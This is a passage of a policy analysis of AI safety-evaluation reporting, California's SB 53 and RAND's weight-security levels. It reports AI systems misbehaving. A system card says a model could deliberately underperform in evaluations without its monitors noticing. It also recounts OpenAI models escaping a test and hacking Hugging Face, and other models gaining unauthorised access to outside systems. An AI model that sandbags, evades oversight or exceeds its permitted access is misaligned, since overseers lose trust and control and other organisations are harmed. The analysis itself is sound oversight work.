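| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison | A score on its own says little about real-world risk |
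| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether anyone disagreed | A hurried decision, or one that no result could have changed, deserves less trust |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for partial information. The information has to be in the report itself, so a link to the paper that introduced the test doesn't count. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly reporting a bad test.

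### A score of 62%

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 62% on a 100-question test of laboratory troubleshooting, and that only a score of 70% or more would be a concern. With so few questions, chance can shift the score by several percentage points. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 52% to 72%. It includes 70%, so the developer can't rule out that the model would reach the threshold on a larger set of similar questions. If the model had scored 62% on 1,000 questions, the interval would run from 59% to 65%, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap between the score and the threshold.

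Some real tests are smaller than the first one. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. A score of 62% on such a test would have an interval from about 45% to 79%. Running the same 33 questions many times would reduce the uncertainty that comes from variation in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from which questions are on the test.

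The 1,000-question result could still mislead, because the interval doesn't reflect how the developer ran the test. The model may have had its safeguards on and refused 120 questions. If the developer counted those refusals as wrong answers, the model got 620 right out of the 880 it attempted, or 70.5%. An attacker who got around the refusals might have a model above the threshold. STREAM's criteria therefore cover which safeguards were active and whether the testers tried to defeat them.

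Weak elicitation can hide even more. The testers may have asked each question once and given the model no tools. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model's average score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% when testers add software that helps it work through problems, allow more time and keep the best of five attempts. A similar gain would raise the 62% to about 78%.

A model might also hold back deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. The experiments pushed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often Astra holds back in ordinary tests. But the finding makes a low score weaker evidence of a lack of ability than it was for older models.

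The reader also needs to know where the 70% threshold came from. If specialists with doctorates average 55% on the test, the model already outperforms them and the threshold looks far too high. If they average 90%, the developer's conclusion is more plausible. The human score needs scrutiny too, because experts given little time and no internet access would score below their ability, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. If the developer chose 70% after seeing the result, the threshold provides very little assurance. STREAM therefore gives full credit only if a report says whether the developer set its thresholds before running the test.

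Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked this kind of context, comparing the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. One of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of a virology test than the model did, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge.

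OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on the same virology test when they had to choose a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who relied on the single-answer scores would have missed this improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation, because it came out after OpenAI's report.

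### What a developer may withhold

STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details of elicitation, such as the prompts that got past a model's safeguards. It also lets them black out the dangerous parts of a sample question, as long as a reader can still see how complex the task is. A developer that withholds details must give them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

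The statement makes this better than plain redaction. For example, the institute could confirm that the testers made a serious attempt to get around the refusals, without revealing their methods. But the public has to trust the institute's judgement.

Developers also worry that publishing questions will contaminate the benchmark. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing a single example gives readers most of the benefit while the rest of the test stays private. This argument is convincing for a test of 1,000 questions and fairly convincing for one of 33.

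### The EU's Model Report

The Code's rules on safety tests apply to models that pose systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out what a signatory must put in its Safety and Security Model Report:

| Subject | What the report must contain |
|---|---|
| The model | How the developer built it, how people use it, and how it should behave, including its standing instructions and the topics it should refuse |
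| The decision to release | Why the risks are acceptable, with what safety margin, and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold |
| Tests | All relevant results, with the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and a comparison with humans where applicable |
| Raw evidence | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| Safeguards | The safety and security measures, with the limitations of the safety measures |
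| Outside evaluators | Their reports, if confidentiality allows, or a justification for not using any |
| Plans | How the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months |

On raw evidence, the Code is stricter than STREAM, under which the developer can choose a single example. The Code's random samples are much harder to skew, but five can easily miss a problem. If a software fault had spoiled 10% of the answers, five random samples would include at least one of them only 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 50 the chance rises above 99%.

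The developer must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the EU market. It can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer immediately provides an interim report with its reasons for going ahead with the release. The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines those reasons, such as an incident or a new ability. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as no riskier than a model the developer has already assessed. Small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail.

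The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public receives only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary need only include "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. Large developers likewise have to provide summaries under California's SB 53.

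In the example, the AI Office could learn that the model had refused 120 questions and that nobody had tried to get around the refusals. A biologist outside government might learn only that the developer considers the risk acceptable. The Code could require signatories to publish the number of questions, the margin of error and the experts' average, since publishing these wouldn't help an attacker.

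### Recent system cards against the criteria

Reed and colleagues graded three reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two analysts scored each test separately, then all three analysts discussed the differences. The companies could object to the results. The analysts had helped to write the standard, but they published the reasons for their scores. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

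Reports had become more detailed by spring 2026, at least at the largest American companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit has experts grade AI companies twice a year, summarises what the developers of nine models disclosed about biological and chemical risk. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the number of questions in several tests, including 350 on virology and 108 on laboratory protocols. It also compared the model's score on the laboratory protocol test with that of 19 people with doctorates. Even with 108 questions, a score of 62% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

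The conclusions were much harder to compare:

| Model | Developer's conclusion on biological and chemical risk |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Needs strong safeguards, but falls short of the threshold for producing novel weapons |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | "High", but below "Critical" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Below the level that triggers an alert |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | "High risk" without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them |
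| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Test results, but no risk level |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No details of any evaluation |
| DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba), Mistral Large 3 | Nothing |

A reader can't tell from these labels whether OpenAI's "High" is more or less serious than Meta's. A plain description of how a model could help an attacker is more useful. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic says it holds this view "with some uncertainty". STREAM's criteria include reporting both the conclusion and any notable doubts about it.

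OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, can also be read against STREAM's questions. Among its most detailed tests are those for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They measure resistance to misuse instead of dangerous knowledge, so the criteria apply only by analogy, but the card covers many of them:

- **Threat:** the prompts in the fixed test concern biology, violence and cyberattacks.
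- **Construction:** other AI models wrote the prompts in the fixed test. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks.
- **Safeguards:** OpenAI tested the model without the filters that protect the finished product.
- **Uncertainty:** the results of the fixed test come with 95% confidence intervals.
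- **Comparison:** the card gives scores for earlier models, and warns that they do worse partly because the prompts were designed to beat them.
- **Scoring:** in a second test, attackers adapt to the model's replies, and Astra succeeds only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

A success rate means little unless the reader knows the number of attempts. A model that withstands 99% of single attacks would withstand 100 independent attacks in a row only 37% of the time. On the interpretation of results, the card concludes that Astra has reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks and lists the extra protections that followed, including stricter isolation and encrypted copies of the model.

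The card gives less detail about its own corrections. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The changelog entry doesn't explain the misconfiguration or give the size of the score changes. STREAM has no criterion for corrections and should add one. The EU's Model Report must include a changelog that explains how and why each update changed the report.

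### Grading the rest of the field

Most models come with far less documentation than these. The *AI Transparency Atlas* found that about 65% of its 100 Hugging Face model cards covered safety evaluation in some form, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 52 for evaluation, so safety results can be hard to find even for a reader who knows what to look for.

In a separate exercise that cost less than $3, the Atlas had three language models vote on how completely developers had documented 50 models. xAI was among the best, with about 80% of the available points. But it received a D- for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its testing. The two results are compatible because the Atlas measured whether public documents covered a topic in detail, while the index's reviewers judged how well the company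 had assessed the danger.

Seven outside experts graded the companies for the index, though not all of them graded every subject. They used public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ and Meta a D+, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. The reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't trace a C+ to particular disclosures. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims.

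The comments on specific gaps are more useful than the grades. Reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it completed that testing only after a period of broad internal use.

A human uplift trial compares how well one group of people does a task with access to a model and how well another group does it without. The index also states that no company ran such trials on these models, which is too strong, because its evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial of this kind. Uplift trials come closer than benchmarks to measuring the real danger, but STREAM offers only preliminary guidance on how to report them.

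### The developers' objections

Safety tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI has dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models score close to the maximum, and it warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones. Anthropic reported in its card for Opus 4.7 that the newest models had solved nearly all of its standard hacking exercises. A law that named particular tests would soon force companies to run useless ones. STREAM and the EU Code are less exposed to this problem because both ask about whichever tests the developer chose.

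A stronger objection is that the most important evidence may no longer come from benchmarks. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe the model. Anthropic's decision on whether the model could automate AI research rested partly on the judgement of a senior employee who had watched colleagues use it. Questions about answer keys and confidence intervals are of little help in assessing such evidence. The EU's Model Report is better suited to it because it calls for a detailed justification of the decision, whatever the evidence.

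A template can also reward form over substance. STREAM gives as many points for describing how a developer recruited its graders as for explaining how it elicited the model's abilities. A team could collect the easy points first, and Reed and colleagues note that some require little more than copying details from a benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, and they consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. Publishing the result for each criterion instead of a total would also help, because readers could see if a report had left out elicitation.

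Complying with STREAM seems manageable. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Human baselines are more expensive, but in their invented example, 15 experts working up to eight hours each at $200 an hour would cost at most $24,000 before bonuses. A developer that can't afford this, or can't legally recruit the experts, may explain why and offer another comparison. Time may be a bigger problem than money, since some developers have given their safety teams only days or even hours to consider results before a release. STREAM's criteria include disclosing how much time the teams had.

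## California's SB 53: published safety frameworks and transparency reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies much more on public documents than the EU does, where the Model Report goes to the AI Office and the public may get a short summary. Since January 2026, the act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of how they applied it. Each company writes its own rules, and the state can seek a penalty if the company breaks them, but the act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

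### Who has to publish what

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

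The act covers only catastrophic risk, so it does not address harms such as a hiring tool unfairly rejecting thousands of applicants. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

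| Disclosure | Who owes it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Permanently online, with a review at least once a year |
| Basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions | All frontier developers | The public | By the model's release |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | Large developers | The public | By the model's release |
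| Summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |

Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also explain how the company uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents, and addresses the risks of internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. Finally, it must cover internal governance, the use of national and international standards, and how the company updates the framework, including when it considers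 a model changed enough to need a new release report.

Each of these items concerns how the company "approaches" a subject, so a company could presumably satisfy the item on outside assessors by stating that it seldom uses them. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks but does not prescribe any particular standards.

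The release report can be part of a system card. The report needs much less detail than STREAM recommends, because the act requires only "summaries" and does not mention sample sizes, elicitation or human baselines.

The summaries about internal use cover models that the public may never have heard of, often a company's most capable. Developers submit them to Cal OES through a confidential portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and Cal OES must limit access to staff who need the information. The act lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention these summaries. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise such restrictions in state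 laws, arguing that information about unreleased models could matter for national security and is of little use if it stays in one state agency.

### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A developer can redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. A reader can then learn, for example, that a redaction covers a security measure rather than a supplier's name. But the act doesn't require anyone to check the justification, so an official would have to become suspicious and demand the original.

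The act prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also can't make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so the act itself provides no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its release report.

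The maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny for the companies the law targets. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes, and the EU could fine it hundreds of times as much. A lawsuit might still hurt the company by creating bad publicity or making business customers doubt its other promises.

Under SB 53, a developer can't punish staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks for telling the attorney general that the company has broken the act, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A safety researcher who knew that the company had skipped a promised test could therefore tell the state, even if the company's published documents didn't reveal it.

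### Answerable for its own promises

Suppose two large developers each finish a model that scores 80% on the same hacking test. The first developer's framework commits it not to release a model that scores above 70% until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work. The second developer's framework commits it only to apply whatever safeguards it considers appropriate. If both release their models without outside testing, the first has broken California law and the second probably hasn't, although the danger to the public is the same.

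Under this arrangement, legislators don't have to choose the 70% figure. They would probably choose badly, and the number would soon be out of date. The arrangement also makes a specific promise enforceable, unlike a pledge such as the Seoul commitments, but it rewards the second company for being vague.

The first company could also change its framework before the release. The act requires a developer to publish a material change and a justification "within 30 days". Read literally, this lets a company drop the 70% rule, release the model the next day and publish the change and its justification almost a month later. Until then, outsiders would judge the release against a rule that no longer applied. Requiring publication before the change takes effect would close this gap with very little extra work for developers.

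A numeric limit in a safety framework helps outsiders check a developer's releases against it, as a case at xAI showed before the act was in force. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that in August 2025 xAI published a framework ruling out deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to coding models, but anyone could see that the score exceeded it. The company later released a version of Grok 4.1 that scored 49%. The score alone can't show whether this reflects a real improvement or training aimed at the test.

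### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after the act took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, reports that the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks. It scored 90% on the one that tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications, compared with 87% for its predecessor. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model was dangerous enough for its "High" cybersecurity level, but couldn't rule this out and treated it as High as a precaution.

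Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, this level triggers protections against outsiders misusing the model and against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project argued OpenAI had released the model without the second kind of protection. Gallagher, who presents the group's case, adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the system card that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

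OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The system card had included this clarification. OpenAI believed the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

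The critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

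The act protects OpenAI less than its reply suggests. The good-faith exemption covers statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so a sincere misreading would not by itself excuse missing safeguards. If the clarification in the system card explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI did not violate the act. If it changed the meaning, it was arguably a material modification, which would have required OpenAI to publish the revised framework with a justification. A court would have to decide which reading is right, and SB 53 doesn't specify how to interpret a document that a company wrote about itself. A judge might interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, or might defer to the company's technical judgement.

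No court has considered the question. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No official action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public since. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, but the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) links it to an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

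That break-in, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked another company in July, revived the argument. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said they clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had found missing from GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and asked where the safeguards were. The later models were more advanced, so the break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it does undermine any later use of the same defence.

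Several experts also thought that the July models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). Under the framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't directly answer whether the models had reached it. Johnston thought a plain reading supported the critics but saw room for dispute, because one definition of the level requires previously unknown exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear how severe the models' exploits were. When Astra reached that level the next month, OpenAI paused some internal work on it until it had stronger security, according to Fortune (2026). The framework led to that pause, but OpenAI alone decided when to invoke it.

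### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have made frontier companies determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. It would also have required annual third-party audits and a way to shut a model down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI's leadership opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

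Newsom then convened the working group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose how they manage risks and others would check those disclosures. Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around this idea in July 2025, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. One version still required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly. Newsom signed a version without those audits that September. SB 53 therefore enacts almost all of the recommended disclosure but much less of the outside checking.

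New York soon adopted a similar compromise. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing amendments that moved it closer to SB 53. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that some differences remain. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework and release reports, and they define a reportable incident in identical words. But New York sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the office makes a difference.

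The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, welcomed the similarity because a company can prepare largely the same documents for California and New York. But New York also copied the weakness of California's law, so in both states a framework that promises little is easy to comply with.

### The first year

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Mission Local's account of the hearing does not suggest that she had found violations. Compliance is hard for the state to judge because it receives little relevant information.

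Most of what outsiders know comes from comparing public documents, as the Midas Project did in February. Gallagher describes another case. On 12 February, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google said the mode ran on the older model and the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

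If Gallagher is right and the model was large enough for SB 53 to cover, Google was required to publish its release report a week earlier than it did. If Deep Think was only an update, the requirement depends on whether Google had "substantially modified" the older model. The act leaves developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide this. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and a jump of more than 50 percentage points seems to qualify. But Google doesn't promise to publish those evaluations, at least in the passage that Gallagher quotes.

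Companies have also begun to separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be the strictest framework of any large developer, with a commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its own safety requirements. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner than the policy because it defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. The website TensorFeed reports that OpenAI did the same in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework, though this needs confirmation.

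This separation could greatly weaken the act, but its legal effect is uncertain. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could argue that a detailed voluntary policy fits this definition whatever the company calls it. Even if a court disagreed, the ban on misleading statements covers everything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company could therefore still be liable if its voluntary policy described a safeguard as already in place when the company knew it wasn't, though probably not if it only changed its mind about a future safeguard.

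Anthropic also weakened the voluntary policy in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change and replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones, although it still considered the framework comparatively detailed.

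This change is weak evidence against SB 53, though critics of the act often cite it. Anthropic had already moved its legal obligations into the other document, and both explanations for the change concern competition and the policy's own incentives. The compliance framework is better evidence because Anthropic wrote it for the act.

### Hollow promises or useful evidence

Gallagher objects that the companies write the standard and then judge their own performance against it. No independent body can settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a model is released. Gallagher thinks adding auditors would not be enough, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find no violation. Gallagher works for the group that accused OpenAI, but this argument depends only on the act's design. Gallagher prefers the model used in financial accounting,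 where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it.

Under SB 53, developers must give the state summaries of "any" assessment of risks from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules encourage companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously unless the law sets a minimum. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they assess these risks and to do what they describe, but it lets them decide how often and how thoroughly to assess them.

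Defenders see the lack of prescribed standards as an advantage. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argued that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". The fullest defence is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by 13 writers led by Scott Singer. It argues that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about risks that later laws can use. Singer also co-wrote the working group's report, so he is partly defending his own recommendation.

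The defence is right that SB 53 has made some failures visible. The Midas Project could make its accusation using only a framework and a system card, and the act made the mismatch between them a possible violation rather than just an embarrassment. But the frameworks themselves can't be credited to the act, because Gallagher cites a count of 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, before it took effect. The most informative disclosure of 2026, OpenAI's account of the July break-in, was also voluntary. State officials had concluded that the incident did not meet the act's reporting threshold. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they treat how detailed the frameworks must be as an open question.

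California could make the frameworks more useful by requiring each company to state, for every threshold it sets, which test it uses, what result counts as crossing it and which safeguard follows. This would meet most of Ball's objection, because engineers would still choose the tests and the thresholds. Companies might set their thresholds very high, as Karnofsky's account of the pressure suggests, but readers could compare them, which they can't do with a promise to act appropriately. OpenAI once fought SB 53 but now wants California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

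The first official evidence is due from January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with companies' names removed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Neither summary has to include anything from the confidential assessments of internal use. The incident summary could also contain very little, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change the definitions of who is covered.

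## RAND's security levels: disclosing how model weights are protected

SB 53 makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it provides no scale for judging a company's claim that its security is robust. The best-known scale comes from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could expect to stop. A developer can state its level without describing its defences, which makes the levels a promising form of disclosure, but RAND did not create a way to check such statements.

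### Why the weights matter most

RAND cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. To run it, they need only the hardware and some knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. The stolen copy doesn't include filters that run on the developer's servers, and the developer can't see what anyone asks it or cut off their access.

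Weights are also easier to defend than the rest of a developer's secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, and much of the training data is public. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or read them out over the phone.

The size of model weights also gives defenders time. Copying a 2-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 27 minutes. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, the same theft takes about six months, and a security team has a good chance of noticing it. A busy chatbot probably has to send out far more text than that, so a public product can't have such a tight limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some considered incredibly useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to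 legitimate work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes also checking the model's outputs, to stretch the time needed for covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two, citing Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in January 2024. The security levels apply only to weights that a developer wants to keep private, because protecting a copy is pointless once anyone can download the weights.

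### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six from government national security. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins, and estimated which of five classes of attacker could use each. It then generally placed each defence at the lowest security level where the attack it prevents is feasible.

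| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the defences added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, access controls, commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people for sensitive actions, two independent layers of security |
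| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that shield the weights while the model runs, four independent layers |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the defences of those below it. A system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but at level 5 a developer could only "plausibly" claim to thwart most of them. RAND believed in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5.

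The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but were deeply divided about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 defences would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. One company's claim to meet level 4 therefore has much less expert agreement behind it than another's claim to meet level 2, even if each company has installed everything on RAND's list.

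A security level also does not guarantee protection against repeated attacks, since defences that stop most single attempts can still fail against many, as with jailbreaks. RAND's level 4 covers states that can mount more than 100 such attacks a year, though not all against the same company.

### Turning the levels into standards

RAND described its lists of defences as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Others have since tried to write standards based on them, beginning with level 5, the highest, because some of its requirements take years to meet. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, wants leading developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft, written as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security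 controls. The acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, although being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

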